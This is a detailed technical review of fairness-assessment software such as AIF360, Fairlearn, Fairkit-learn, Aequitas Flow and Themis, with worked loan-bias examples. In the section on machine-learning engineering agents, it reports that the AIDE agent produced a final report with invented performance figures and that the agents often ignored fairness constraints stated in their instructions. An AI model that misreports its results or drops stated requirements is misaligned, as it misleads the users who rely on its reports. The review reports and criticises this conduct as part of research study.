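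Mahoney and colleagues demonstrate a more elaborate algorithm, optimized pre-processing, on the Adult data. They take race as the sensitive attribute, with white people as the privileged group and everyone else as the unprivileged group. In the training data, the share of people with high incomes is 10.5 percentage points lower in the unprivileged group. The algorithm edits the records and labels, which reduces the gap to 5.1 points. The tutorial doesn't include training a model on the edited data, so they don't measure how much fairer the predictions would be or how much accuracy they would lose.

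The demonstration also relies on a function, written for the Adult data, that sets how serious each change to a person's record is. A bank would need a programmer to write a version that encodes its own judgements. For example, it may accept changing an applicant's age group by one step but not relabelling a defaulter as a reliable payer.

Mahoney and colleagues at IBM write that AIF360 suits only "allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes", where people want some statistical sameness between groups. Even then, they regard the code as a starting point for a wider discussion among the people affected. The bank's case fits these conditions because loans are an allocation and the records include gender. The code-library recommender that d'Aloisio and colleagues use as an example fits less clearly, since few people would want popular and obscure libraries to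 be recommended equally often.

### Fairlearn: any function, split by group

Fairlearn has no equivalent of the dataset object. Its main tool for assessment is MetricFrame, a class that takes any function of the true and predicted labels and applies it to each group:

```python
frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"acceptance rate": selection_rate, "people": count},
    y_true=repaid, y_pred=accepted,
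    sensitive_features=gender)
```

MetricFrame first applies each function to all 300 borrowers, which gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.60. It then applies the function to each gender separately, which gives 0.65 and 0.50. On request, it calculates the difference between the largest and smallest group values (0.15) or the ratio of the smallest to the largest (0.77). It can also calculate the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, which is 0.10 here. Anyone reporting "the difference" should therefore specify which one they mean.

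MetricFrame also accepts functions from outside Fairlearn. Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* uses scikit-learn's F-beta score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with the true positive rate. A setting named beta determines how much each counts. The example uses one line of code to wrap the function so that beta is always 0.6, then passes it to MetricFrame along with the selection rate. On the Adult data, the overall F-beta score is 0.68 and the selection rate is 0.19.

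Users can pass several sensitive attributes to MetricFrame at once, and it forms every combination of their values. The small example in Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* splits 18 records by two attributes into six groups. Three of these have only two members, and the true positive rates range from 0 to 1. The example displays group sizes next to the metric, which is a simple way to keep readers from reading too much into rates for such small groups. A combination with no members gets "NaN" (not a number). MetricFrame can also estimate a metric's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the metric on many random resamples of the data.

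Control features split the data into groups that are not compared with each other. If the bank passes loan size as a control feature, MetricFrame compares men with women separately among small loans and among large ones. For the Berkeley admissions data, the control feature would be department. Deciding which differences between applicants are legitimate enough to control for is a judgement about the domain, and it matters because a bank could make almost any gap disappear by controlling for enough variables.

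### A custom metric: the cost of wrongly refused loans

Equalized odds holds for the bank's model, but a wrongful refusal may still hurt women more, for instance if other lenders would charge them higher interest. Suppose the bank estimates how much extra interest each borrower would have paid elsewhere and stores the result in a column named `cost`. Neither library has a ready-made metric for this. A programmer can write one in a few lines:

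```python
import numpy as np

def refusal_cost(y_true, y_pred, sample_weight):
    refused = (np.asarray(y_true) == 1) & (np.asarray(y_pred) == 0)
    if not refused.any():
        return 0.0
    return np.asarray(sample_weight)[refused].mean()
```

The function picks out the borrowers who repaid but whom the model would refuse, and averages their costs. Both libraries use the name `sample_weight` for a column with one number per person, so the same function works in both. In Fairlearn the programmer passes it to MetricFrame:

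```python
frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics=refusal_cost, y_true=repaid, y_pred=accepted,
    sensitive_features=gender,
    sample_params={"sample_weight": cost})

frame.by_group       # men 400, women 500
frame.difference()   # 100
frame.ratio()        # 0.8
```

The newer interface of AIF360 has a function named `difference`, which compares the privileged group with everyone else on "an arbitrary metric":

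```python
difference(refusal_cost, repaid, accepted, prot_attr=gender,
           priv_group="men", sample_weight=cost)   # 100
```

AIF360 subtracts the men's value from the women's, so 100 means that a wrongful refusal costs a woman $100 more than a man on average. A positive value here means that women did worse, whereas with statistical parity it means that they did better, because a loan is a benefit and a cost is a harm. The programmer has to explain this to whoever reads the result.

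The code also divides the total cost by the number of wrongful refusals, a decision that is easy to overlook. If it divided by the number of borrowers, the average would be $12,000 / 200 = $60 for men and $5,000 / 100 = $50 for women, and men would now seem worse off. The first average measures how badly a refusal hurts the person refused, and the second measures the burden on the whole group. The bank's lending and legal experts ought to choose between them, but a programmer working alone may well pick one without realising there is a choice.

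### Adding a metric by subclassing

In AIF360's older interface, a programmer adds a metric by writing a subclass, a new class that inherits everything from an existing one. AIF360's own ClassificationMetric, for example, is a subclass of BinaryLabelDatasetMetric. A programmer at the bank would write a subclass of ClassificationMetric with a method for the refusal cost. If the method accepts an argument for the privileged or unprivileged group, as the built-in ones do, the inherited `difference` and `ratio` methods can compare the two groups.

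Subclassing takes more work than passing a function, but it can express some metrics that MetricFrame can't compute on its own, because MetricFrame applies a function to one group at a time. One such metric is d'Aloisio and colleagues' measure for the library recommender, the share of unpopular libraries among all recommendations. Computed within a single group, this share is always 1 for unpopular libraries and 0 for popular ones. A Fairlearn user can count the recommendations in each group with MetricFrame but has to calculate the share separately.

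In an AIF360 subclass, the programmer can use both groups at once. If the dataset's labels record whether the system recommended each library, the metric is one line:

```python
self.num_positives(privileged=False) / self.num_positives()
```

The metric combines two counts that AIF360 already provides, so it is also a simple case of metric composition. With ten unpopular libraries among 100 recommendations, it returns 0.1. d'Aloisio and colleagues present it as an example of the unusual metrics that users need to be able to define, but a programmer could already have defined it in AIF360.

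### Measuring a custom metric is easier than enforcing it

The bank can now measure the gap in refusal costs, but it can't simply use either library to train a model without that gap. Delaney and colleagues report that most of AIF360's mitigation methods don't let the user choose the fairness metric, though the meta fair classifier takes one as part of its input. Fairlearn's methods are more adjustable, but by Delaney and colleagues' count they enforce five standard definitions of fairness, which don't include the refusal cost.

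The bank could do this indirectly by training many models with different settings and keeping one that combines good accuracy with a small gap. Software that searches through settings needs a single number to compare, but MetricFrame returns one for each group. Fairlearn's *Assessment* describes `make_derived_metric`, which turns a function such as `refusal_cost` into a new function that returns only the difference or ratio. AIF360's `difference` already returns one number, though the programmer has to take its absolute value, because otherwise the search would favour models that harm men. Neither method guarantees a small gap, because the search can only choose among the models that the bank has trained.

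### Binary labels, two groups and tables

Some parts of these libraries handle only yes-or-no predictions, two groups or tabular data, but none of these limits applies to every part. Published comparisons often describe them as limits of the libraries as a whole.

In AIF360's older interface, ClassificationMetric raises an error unless the labels in both datasets have exactly two permitted values, favourable and unfavourable. A bank that offers loans at three interest rates would have to decide which rates count as favourable. With AIF360's newer `difference` function and Fairlearn's MetricFrame, the labels allowed depend on the metric. Both can also compare groups on numerical predictions if the programmer supplies a suitable function, such as one that calculates the average error in predicted income.

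AIF360 usually compares two groups. Its newer interface counts everyone outside the privileged group as unprivileged, so an assessment by race may compare white applicants with all other applicants combined. A model that favoured Asian applicants and disadvantaged Black applicants might then show little or no gap. A few of AIF360's metrics, including some based on the Theil index, use every combination of groups. Fairlearn handles any number of groups by default.

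The restriction to tabular data applies mainly to mitigation. Delaney and colleagues write that, according to the documentation, neither library works for language or computer vision, but one of the three tutorials IBM published with AIF360 in 2018 covered classifying faces by gender. The maintainers describe AIF360 as best suited to tabular data but add that most metrics require only labels and the sensitive attribute. A hospital could put an image model's diagnoses in one column and the patients' ages in another, then use either library to compare error rates. Assessing individual fairness would be harder because it requires a measure of how similar two images are. Someone would have to convert a chatbot's free-text answers into labels or scores before using either library.

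### What each library automates

| Task | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing attribute, outcome and groups | The user names them in code; detectors can suggest subgroups | The user passes a column of group labels |
| Choosing a metric | The user picks one of about 70 methods or writes one | The user picks a function or writes one |
| Calculating it by group | Automatic, mostly for two groups | Automatic, for any number of groups |
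| Setting a tolerance and judging | The user | The user |
| Reducing the gap | More than ten algorithms, which the user selects and tunes | Five algorithms, which the user selects and tunes |

Both libraries automate the calculation of fairness metrics but little else in the assessment. They save a data scientist from writing and checking formulas, which is useful because two gaps can easily cancel out or a sign can change its meaning. But someone still has to write the program that carries out the assessment. Neither library generates it, so neither would meet d'Aloisio and colleagues' strict definition of automated assessment.

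### Custom metrics without a separate bias model

AIF360's StandardDataset takes arguments for the sensitive attribute, the favourable outcome and the privileged group, which is nearly everything that a bias model contains. However, these arguments refer to the columns and values of one table. If the bank buys a competitor whose records have a column for "sex" with the codes 1 and 2, the programmer has to write the arguments again. A legal expert would have to find them in the code to check them.

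Fairlearn stores even less, because MetricFrame receives the group labels but the user never states which group is at risk. This fits the maintainers' focus on harms, and they avoid the word "bias" when describing what the library does. The user guide distinguishes, for example, allocation harms, such as withholding a loan, from quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for some people. These categories can help a team decide what to measure, but users cannot record in the software that they are studying an allocation harm to women.

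In introducing their own tool, d'Aloisio and colleagues write that existing toolkits don't let users customise the concepts of bias and fairness or the corresponding metrics. This is wrong about metrics in AIF360 and Fairlearn, which both meet the survey's definition of the custom-metric feature as worded. Both could also count as supporting metric composition, since a few lines of Python can combine existing measures, but neither could count as supporting an abstract bias definition.

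The claim that most toolkits lack custom metrics may still hold for the survey's 27 research tools, but the two most popular libraries do support them. However, the bank's lending and legal experts cannot state or check such a metric themselves. They have to tell a programmer what they mean by the cost of a refusal and trust that the programmer has divided by the right number.

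## Fairkit-learn, Aequitas Flow and language-model agents: automating the choice of model

A bank that uses AIF360 or Fairlearn to choose among many candidate models needs a programmer to write the code that trains, measures and compares them. Fairkit-learn and Aequitas Flow, two free Python toolkits, automate that work. In some newer systems, a language model also suggests the metric, writes the code or drafts the report.

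### Fairkit-learn's search

Fairkit-learn combines scikit-learn's learning algorithms with AIF360's fairness metrics and mitigation methods. The programmer must supply a dataset, the sensitive attribute, at least one learning algorithm and the metrics to compare (Johnson and Brun, 2022), and set one or more thresholds. With a threshold of 0.7, for instance, a bank lends only if the model's estimated probability of repayment is at least 70 per cent.

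Users can optionally provide a range of values for the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. They can also provide a list of AIF360 algorithms that alter the data before training or the predictions afterwards.

Fairkit-learn then tries every combination, which is called a grid search. For example, two learning algorithms with five settings each, three thresholds and the choice of whether to reweigh the data give 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 60 candidates. The number grows quickly, so memory and computing power limit how many a user can try.

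Nobody wants to read through 60 results, so Fairkit-learn plots only the Pareto-optimal ones. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose the bank from the previous section compares its current model, A, with three others:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | $100 |
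| B | 0.78 | 0.06 | $80 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.09 | $10 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.02 | $40 |

If only accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates are considered, B beats C on both, so C drops out. A, B and D remain because none of them beats another on both metrics. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the gap by nine. The bank can see this trade-off in the search results, but it has to decide for itself whether to accept it.

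If the bank adds the refusal cost as a third metric, C returns to the Pareto set because it has the smallest gap in that cost. The set therefore depends on which metrics the user includes, and a bank that didn't think of refusal costs would not see C on the plot.

Johnson and Brun demonstrate the search on the COMPAS data with three learning algorithms. It trains about 80 models, of which seven are Pareto-optimal. Accepting 63 per cent accuracy instead of 68 raises the disparate impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.69. That is still below the common cutoff of 0.8, so a Pareto-optimal model isn't necessarily fair. Adversarial debiasing, an algorithm meant to produce fair models, produced less fair ones here than ordinary random forests did, which is a good argument for running a search.

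Fairkit-learn's search can use a user-defined metric, which a programmer adds through a wrapper class. The search then computes that metric for every candidate model. As with a hand-written search, this doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### A user study with 54 students

*Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) compared Fairkit-learn with scikit-learn and AIF360. The participants were 30 undergraduates and 24 graduate students on a software engineering course, who did the study as homework. About half had used scikit-learn before, one had used AIF360 and none had used Fairkit-learn.

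Each student completed three tasks, each with a different tool and a different dataset (COMPAS, German credit or Adult). In each task, the student had to find the most accurate model, the fairest model and the one that best balanced the two. The researchers split the students into six groups that used the tools in different orders, so that practice would not favour whichever tool came last.

When students looked only for the fairest model, they generally did better with AIF360 than with Fairkit-learn, and better with either than with scikit-learn. When they tried to balance fairness and accuracy, the models they chose with Fairkit-learn were generally fairer than those they chose with the other two tools and about as accurate. The improvement over scikit-learn was largest on the Adult data.

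The AIF360 result is surprising because Fairkit-learn includes AIF360's algorithms, so students could have found the same models with it. The difference probably comes from how the students used the tools. A plot of accuracy against fairness may encourage people to compromise between the two even when the task doesn't require it. Johnson and colleagues also observed that students sometimes failed to pick the fairest model with the information in front of them.

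The headline figure, that Fairkit-learn's users can select models up to 67 per cent fairer and 10 per cent more accurate, comes from a comparison with scikit-learn, a weak baseline because it has no fairness metrics. For one of the three hypotheses, the researchers compared the students' choices with scikit-learn models on default settings, an even weaker baseline that almost any search should beat. The comparison with AIF360 is more informative, but they used a two-sample t-test, which does not account for the same students having used all three tools.

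When students in the study had only scikit-learn and no fairness tool, 25 used some metric to find the fairest model, and 21 of them used accuracy or something close to it. Eight of the 21 chose a model because it was the most accurate, while three thought that lower accuracy was a sign of fairness. Another 15 students described their choice as an educated guess. Seven wrote their own metric, which suggests that some programmers will define one if they have to. The tasks did not include adding a metric to Fairkit-learn, so the study doesn't show how easy that is.

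### The Aequitas audit toolkit and its decision tree

The original Aequitas toolkit (unrelated to the test generator of the same name) audits predictions but doesn't train models. The user gives it a table with each person's score, true label and group, and can name a reference group. For each group, Aequitas builds a confusion matrix, which counts each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. It then compares the resulting rates between groups.

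Saleiro and colleagues, who built the toolkit, also drew up a decision tree for choosing a metric. The user first decides whether the concern is whom the model selects or whom its errors harm. For selection, the user chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers proportional to group size. For errors, the user decides whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. Detaining someone before trial is punitive, so false positives do the harm, and the tree leads to metrics that compare false positives between groups. A loan helps the borrower, so false negatives matter more.

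For the bank, this path can lead to a comparison of how often the model refuses men and women who would have repaid. This is another form of equal opportunity, and the bank's model passes with a gap of zero. No path leads to the cost of a refusal, because every branch ends in a metric that the toolkit already has. The tree makes it easier to choose among existing metrics, as does a similar one in FairML, the modelling-language tool, but it doesn't let a lending expert add new ones.

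### Aequitas Flow: from dataset to plots

Aequitas Flow, which Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, developed with two universities, adds the training of models to the audit. The programmer describes an experiment in a configuration file and starts it with two lines of Python. The experiment then runs through these steps:

1. It loads a dataset and splits it into parts for training, validation and testing. Users can choose one of eleven built-in tables or supply their own.
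2. It applies methods from a list of 15, which covers mitigation before, during and after training.
3. An optimizer picks hyperparameters for each method, trains the models and stores them. The user sets the number of trials and the search strategy, for example random or grid search.
4. The audit computes performance and fairness metrics for each model.
5. The toolkit plots the results.

One plot helps practitioners choose a model. It shows the Pareto set and highlights the model with the best trade-off. Another is for researchers who want to compare methods. In the published example, it combines the true positive rate with predictive equality, a measure of how similar the groups' false positive rates are:

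Score = α × true positive rate + (1 − α) × predictive equality

The plot shows how each method scores as α goes from 0, where only fairness counts, to 1, where only performance counts. This is more informative than a single ranking, because a method can lead at one value of α and trail at another. Someone who uses the model highlighted in the first plot without looking further accepts a weighting of fairness and performance that nobody at the bank chose.

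*Aequitas Flow*, the 2024 paper by the toolkit's developers, compares it with three others:

| Feature | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas (original) | Aequitas Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness metrics | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigation before training | Yes | Partial | No | Yes |
| Mitigation during training | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mitigation after training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
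| Standard interfaces for extensions | Partial | Partial | No | Yes |
| Hyperparameter optimization | No | No | No | Yes |
| Binary classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression (predicting quantities) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model selection | No | No | Partial | Yes |
| Comparison of methods | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plots | No | Partial | Yes | Yes |

The developers chose the features compared in the table, and their own toolkit has all of them except regression. The paper doesn't explain why AIF360, which has about 70 metrics, is rated only "partial" for group fairness metrics. The table also omits Fairkit-learn, which could already search hyperparameters and plot Pareto sets in 2022.

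The row on interfaces has better support. The developers point out that one of AIF360's classes, DisparateImpactRemover, does not implement most of the methods its parent class declares. Code that works with one AIF360 algorithm may therefore break with another, a serious obstacle to a search that has to swap algorithms automatically.

No row covers custom metrics or bias models. The developers say users can customise metrics, but they describe interfaces only for datasets and methods, and don't show the optimizer working with a user-supplied metric. The refusal cost would be hard to support because the audit works from a confusion matrix, which records how many people the model wrongly refused but not what each refusal cost them. A programmer would probably have to extend the audit code before the search could optimise such a metric.

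### Which parts of fairness work a search can take over

Both toolkits are used after somebody has chosen the data, the groups and usually the metrics. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) argue that much unfairness arises in those earlier choices, or after the model is in use. They write about automated machine learning (AutoML), software that selects and tunes models, and the group includes AutoML researchers and a lead author of a paper on Fairlearn.

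A machine learning project can be divided into five stages: understanding the problem, preparing the data, modelling, evaluating the model against real-world goals, and deployment. AutoML mostly handles modelling. A city could use machine learning to catch welfare fraud, or to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. The choice between these projects is made in the first stage, before modelling begins, and it affects fairness more than any hyperparameter does.

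The data also have problems. Arrest records, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and no program can detect this from the records alone. Changing something other than the model may also be a better remedy. If software wrongly flags some defendants as likely to reoffend, a court could reduce the harm by sending flagged defendants to a community programme instead of jail.

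An optimizer given a metric may also choose a poor model that meets the target, as in the university example. An employer could equalise interview rates by inviting the least qualified women, or a model could equalise false positive rates by making more mistakes about the group that had fewer. Weerts and colleagues concede that such extreme solutions would rarely remain in a Pareto set, since they also reduce accuracy, but milder versions are hard to spot. People also tend to trust automated suggestions too much. The paper recommends designing the software so that users have to stop and think before they accept a default.

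Developers of these tools have a good reply, much of which comes from Weerts and colleagues. Choosing a metric is just as hard for someone who tunes models by hand. If an automated search does the tuning, the team has more time to discuss the metric and can see within hours what trade-offs each definition of fairness would involve. The software can also warn users about groups that are too small or differing base rates, and prevent common evaluation mistakes.

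Most fairness-aware AutoML systems accept any fairness metric, because the search needs only a number from each trained model. Weerts and colleagues name one exception, the fairness extension of the AutoML library FLAML, which relies on a training algorithm that works for a limited number of metrics. Being able to use any metric is important for a bank with an unusual fairness concern, and it can compensate for mitigation algorithms that usually enforce only standard definitions. One study they cite found that ordinary algorithms tuned under a fairness constraint performed as well as, or better than, algorithms with fairness built in.

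The evidence for these systems is thin, however. Weerts and colleagues list nine studies, none of which used more than four datasets and seven of which used the Adult dataset. They refuse to endorse such benchmarks as proof of progress on fairness.

They also prefer a full Pareto set to a search with a fixed limit, because people often revise the limit once they see the alternatives. In either case the measurements are noisy, so a model that meets a limit on one sample may miss it on the next. The bank's test data has 200 men and 100 women, which gives the gap in acceptance rates a standard error of about 0.06. Model B's measured gap is 0.06, so its true gap could be close to zero or near 0.12. Searching through more candidates makes the problem worse, because the model with the best score is more likely to have scored well by chance.

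Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated" and that domain experts have to guide the process. Their conclusion is compatible with automating nearly all of the modelling. It is harder to say whether software can help with the choices around the modelling, but language models have made that seem more feasible.

### Language models that suggest the metric or write the report

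*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application for people without technical training. The user uploads a table, and a language model reads a statistical summary of it and recommends a sensitive attribute, an outcome to predict, a fairness metric and a mitigation method. The user can accept or change each suggestion. The system then tunes a model until the fairness gap is close to a limit the user has set.

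Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent with five language models, two datasets, two metrics and two mitigation methods, with a target gap of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01. The gap was between 0.04 and 0.06 in all 40 results. Accuracy was about 0.82 to 0.85 on the Adult data and about 0.90 on data about law students, apart from one model that scored 0.73.

These results show that the tuning works, but not how good the language model's advice was, because Dai and colleagues don't report how often it suggested the wrong attribute or metric. The Adult dataset is also an easy test of that advice, because its sensitive attributes are familiar. FairAgent can optimise only demographic parity or equalized odds. Using another metric requires changing the code, which the intended users can't do.

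FairMind divides the work differently. Ordinary code does the calculations, and a language model only turns the numbers into a report. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built it to examine datasets, so it doesn't search for models. The user names the outcome, the sensitive attribute and two kinds of other variables. Mediators lie on the path from the attribute to the outcome, as working hours might between gender and income. Confounders are related to both but are not a result of the attribute. FairMind then splits the gap between groups:

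Total variation = total effect + spurious effect

The total variation is the plain difference in outcome rates. The total effect is the part that the attribute causes, directly or through the mediators, and the spurious effect is the part due to confounders.

Whether the analysis finds discrimination can depend on how the user labels the variables. In one example on the Adult data, with education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of those points. In another, the confounders are native country and family relationship, and the mediators are occupation and working hours. The gap is about 17 points, but the total effect of gender is only half a point, and Berarducci and colleagues find no substantial discrimination. The relationship column contains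 the values "husband" and "wife", so adjusting for it comes close to adjusting for gender itself. A fluent report on the second analysis could reassure readers who should question its setup.

Berarducci and colleagues also gave a language model the raw records of 395 school students and had it do the whole analysis. The model miscalculated the total effect, drew a wrong conclusion about study time, and used 15,150 tokens (the units in which language models process text), compared with 5,673 for FairMind. One example can't establish an error rate, but it supports leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. FairMind computes a fixed set of effects. The FairMind paper shows how the formulas could include a user's own ratings of how good or bad each outcome is, but not how to add a different metric.

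*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) counts the failures of two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, which write and improve machine-learning programs from a description in plain English. The agents had to write a program that recognised skin cancer in photographs and worked equally well on light and dark skin. The researchers wrote four versions of the instructions, from one that didn't mention fairness to one that named a metric and suggested methods, and ran each agent seven times on each version.

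None of AIDE's seven programs measured fairness or read the skin-tone column when the instruction was "Be fair towards skin tone". When the instructions named the metric, three of the seven measured it correctly and tried to improve it. All seven did so when the instructions also suggested methods. MLZero did worse. Only two of its seven programs reported results by skin tone when the instructions named the metric, and only two reweighted the skin-tone groups when the instructions suggested doing so.

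None of this made the models fairer. On images of the darkest skin, they were often close to guessing whether a lesion was malignant or benign, and giving those images more weight didn't help. A program written by experts had a much smaller gap between skin tones than any of the agents' programs. Both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, and much more capable ones have since appeared, so these failure rates may be out of date.

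The experiment suggests that users could state a custom metric in English, as well as in Python or a domain-specific language. A dermatologist can write that the gap in performance between light and dark skin should be minimal. Anyone can do this, but an agent may ignore the sentence or implement something else, whereas a formal language has fixed rules for turning a definition into a program. The agents' search also ranked candidate programs by predictive performance, so naming a fairness metric in the instructions did not guarantee that the search would optimise it.

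The person who wrote the sentence may not notice the difference. Because of a bug in AIDE, some runs ended without a working program, and the agent still produced a final report with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues found the problem because they could read the code and logs, which a dermatologist working alone probably couldn't.

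## Themis, Astraea and AequeVox: tools that generate test cases

Fairness testing tools create inputs, run a system on them and look for differences in output that come from a sensitive attribute. Themis does this for decision-making software, Astraea for language software and AequeVox for speech recognition. AIF360 and Fairlearn instead compute metrics from predictions that a model has already made about people in a dataset.

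A fairness test compares a program's outputs with each other, so testers don't need to know the correct output for each input, as they usually do with ordinary software. If a bank's software accepts a man's loan application and refuses an otherwise identical one from a woman, something is wrong, whether or not either applicant would have repaid. The bank therefore needs no labelled dataset and can test purchased software before using it on customers.

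Without labels, however, a test can't measure errors. Equal opportunity compares people who would have repaid, and an invented applicant has no repayment record. For the same reason, such a test can't show that wrongful refusals harm women more than men, as in the earlier loan example.

### Themis: changing one field in a loan application

Themis needs the program to be tested and an input schema, which lists each field of a valid input and the values it can take. For loan software, the schema might list gender, age band, income band, savings band and employment status. The tester has to group numbers into bands because Themis works with categories. The tester also chooses a confidence level and a margin of error.

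Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) define two scores in *Fairness Testing*. The group discrimination score is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions across groups. It is calculated like Fairlearn's demographic parity difference, but on generated inputs. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which changing only the sensitive attribute changes the decision.

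Suppose Themis generates 1,000 loan applications and runs the software twice on each, once with "man" in the gender field and once with "woman". Everything else stays the same. The results might be:

| Decision | Applications |
|---|---|
| Accepts both versions | 510 |
| Accepts only the man's version | 40 |
| Accepts only the woman's version | 30 |
| Refuses both versions | 420 |

Gender changed the decision in 70 cases, so the causal score is 0.07. The software accepted 550 applications from men and 540 from women, so the group score is 0.01. Bias against men and bias against women nearly cancel out in the acceptance rates, so a bank that checked only those rates would miss the 70 applicants whose gender decided the outcome.

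The 1,000 applications are a sample, so the score has a margin of error:

Margin = z √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here p is the score, r is the number of applications and z depends on the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96 and the margin is about 0.016, so the true score probably lies between 0.054 and 0.086. Themis keeps generating inputs until the margin is smaller than the tester's limit. In one experiment, Galhotra and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 at 99 per cent confidence. About 175 applications would meet that limit here, but the bank would have only a wide range for the score, from 0.02 to 0.12.

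### Generated applicants and real ones

Themis picks the values of the other fields uniformly at random, so income is unrelated to gender among the applicants it generates, though the two are often related among real applicants. If the bank's model in the earlier example ignored gender and its gap in acceptance rates came entirely from income, both Themis scores would be zero, apart from sampling error.

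Galhotra and colleagues recognise this problem. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery, and it left out minority neighbourhoods even though race wasn't an input. To detect such cases, a tester can give Themis inputs that resemble the real population, and Themis computes what Galhotra and colleagues call apparent discrimination. They didn't evaluate this feature. Using it also makes testing less convenient, because the bank again needs realistic customer data, although it still doesn't need to know who repaid.

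Changing a single field can also create unrealistic records. In the Adult data, for instance, changing only a husband's gender produces a female husband. A model may produce odd results for such a record, and those results reveal little about how it treats real women.

### Twenty systems and a search for suspect fields

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on the Adult and German credit data. Twelve versions used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained to be fair with respect to gender, had a group score of 0.5 per cent for gender but a causal score of 11.3 per cent. It also had a causal score of 38.4 per cent for race, which it was not trained to protect.

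According to the paper's abstract, methods for removing discrimination sometimes discriminated against as much as 98 per cent of a set of inputs. In the results, however, the 98 per cent figure is for an ordinary algorithm without such a method, when both country and race could change. The highest figure listed for a system with a fairness method is 77.2 per cent, when gender, marital status and race could all change.

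Small differences between the scores mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score can never exceed the causal score, yet in several of their measurements it does, probably because of sampling error. In one case, the group score is 8.9 per cent and the causal score is 7.2 per cent.

Themis can also search for every combination of fields whose score exceeds a threshold the tester sets. The 13 fields used from the Adult data have 8,191 possible combinations. Adding a field to a combination can never lower its score, so once Themis finds a combination above the threshold, it skips all the larger ones that contain it. Across the systems tested, this cut the number of tests by a factor of 26 for causal scores and 151 for group scores (geometric means).

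Like AIF360's subgroup detectors, the search can reveal something nobody suspected, but a domain expert has to review the results. A bank, for instance, would expect a high score for income.

### What Themis's credit for custom metrics amounts to

Themis is one of only two tools that d'Aloisio and colleagues credit with custom metrics. The abstract of the paper they scored, *Themis* by Angell, Johnson and colleagues, doesn't support this. It describes a tool that measures "two types of discrimination". A user can choose the attributes, the threshold and the population of inputs, but these choices only change what goes into the two existing scores.

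The output distance function that Galhotra and colleagues define in the 2017 paper is the nearest thing to a custom metric. Some software returns more than a yes-or-no answer. A travel site, for instance, returns an ordered list of hotels, and two lists may differ trivially or in a way that costs the customer money. A domain expert could specify what counts as unequal treatment by defining a function that rates the difference between two outputs from 0 to 1, and the scores could then use this rating instead of an exact comparison.

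But Galhotra and colleagues write only that their definitions could be extended this way, and they assume yes-or-no decisions for the rest of the paper. Themis is open source, so a programmer could add the function. On this evidence, the tick means that users could extend Themis by writing code, an option that AIF360 and Fairlearn already offer in a more developed form.

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky had by then built a specification language that came closer to what the survey's criterion describes. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the wider field, describes how developers use the language to write their own fairness rules into a program, which checks them as it runs.

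### Astraea: sentences from a grammar

Language software takes sentences as input, and a schema of fields can't describe those. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, in *ASTRAEA*, use a context-free grammar, a set of rules that build a sentence by replacing each placeholder with words or with other placeholders. A very small one might be:

```text
Sentence   → Occupation "feels" Emotion
Occupation → "The CEO" | "The cleaner"
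Emotion    → "enraged" | "excited"
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. The user names Occupation as the sensitive attribute, and Astraea picks an emotion at random and writes the sentence once for each occupation. A sentiment detector should give these sentences the same label because the emotion is the same. When Soremekun and colleagues tested Google's service, it rated the sentence about the enraged CEO as negative (−0.7) and the one about the enraged cleaner as positive (0.6).

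This kind of testing is called metamorphic testing. The tester specifies how the answers to related inputs should compare, without stating the right answer for any input.

Astraea chooses words at random in a first round of tests and calculates how often each word appears in failed tests. In a second round, it uses the words with the worst results more often. It also reports words with unusually high failure rates. In NeuralCoref, a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to, 98 per cent of the sentences containing "CEO" failed because the program linked "he" but not "she" to the CEO. A developer can add sentences with such words to the training data. In one sentiment model, this reduced violations by an average of 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

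### Eighteen systems and 102,536 violations

Soremekun and colleagues tested 18 systems on three tasks. Grouped by task, their counts are:

| Task | Systems | Test cases | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking pronouns to people | 3 | 68,740 | 20,664 | 30% |
| Filling in a missing word | 4 | 137,562 | 39,205 | 29% |
| Detecting sentiment | 11 | 366,898 | 42,667 | 12% |
| Total | 18 | 573,200 | 102,536 | 18% |

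For the missing-word task, the total includes violations from six runs of the same kind of test at different tolerances, so it is not a count of separate faults. There were 13,003 violations at the strictest tolerance, 0.05, and 2,811 at the loosest, 0.3.

The overall rate of 18 per cent also depends on the search. It was 13 per cent in the random round and 23 per cent in the round that favoured troublesome words. Favouring those words helps developers find faults, but it means the overall rate is not an estimate of how often the systems treat people unfairly. Themis's scores are better suited to estimating this because they come from a random sample and have a margin of error.

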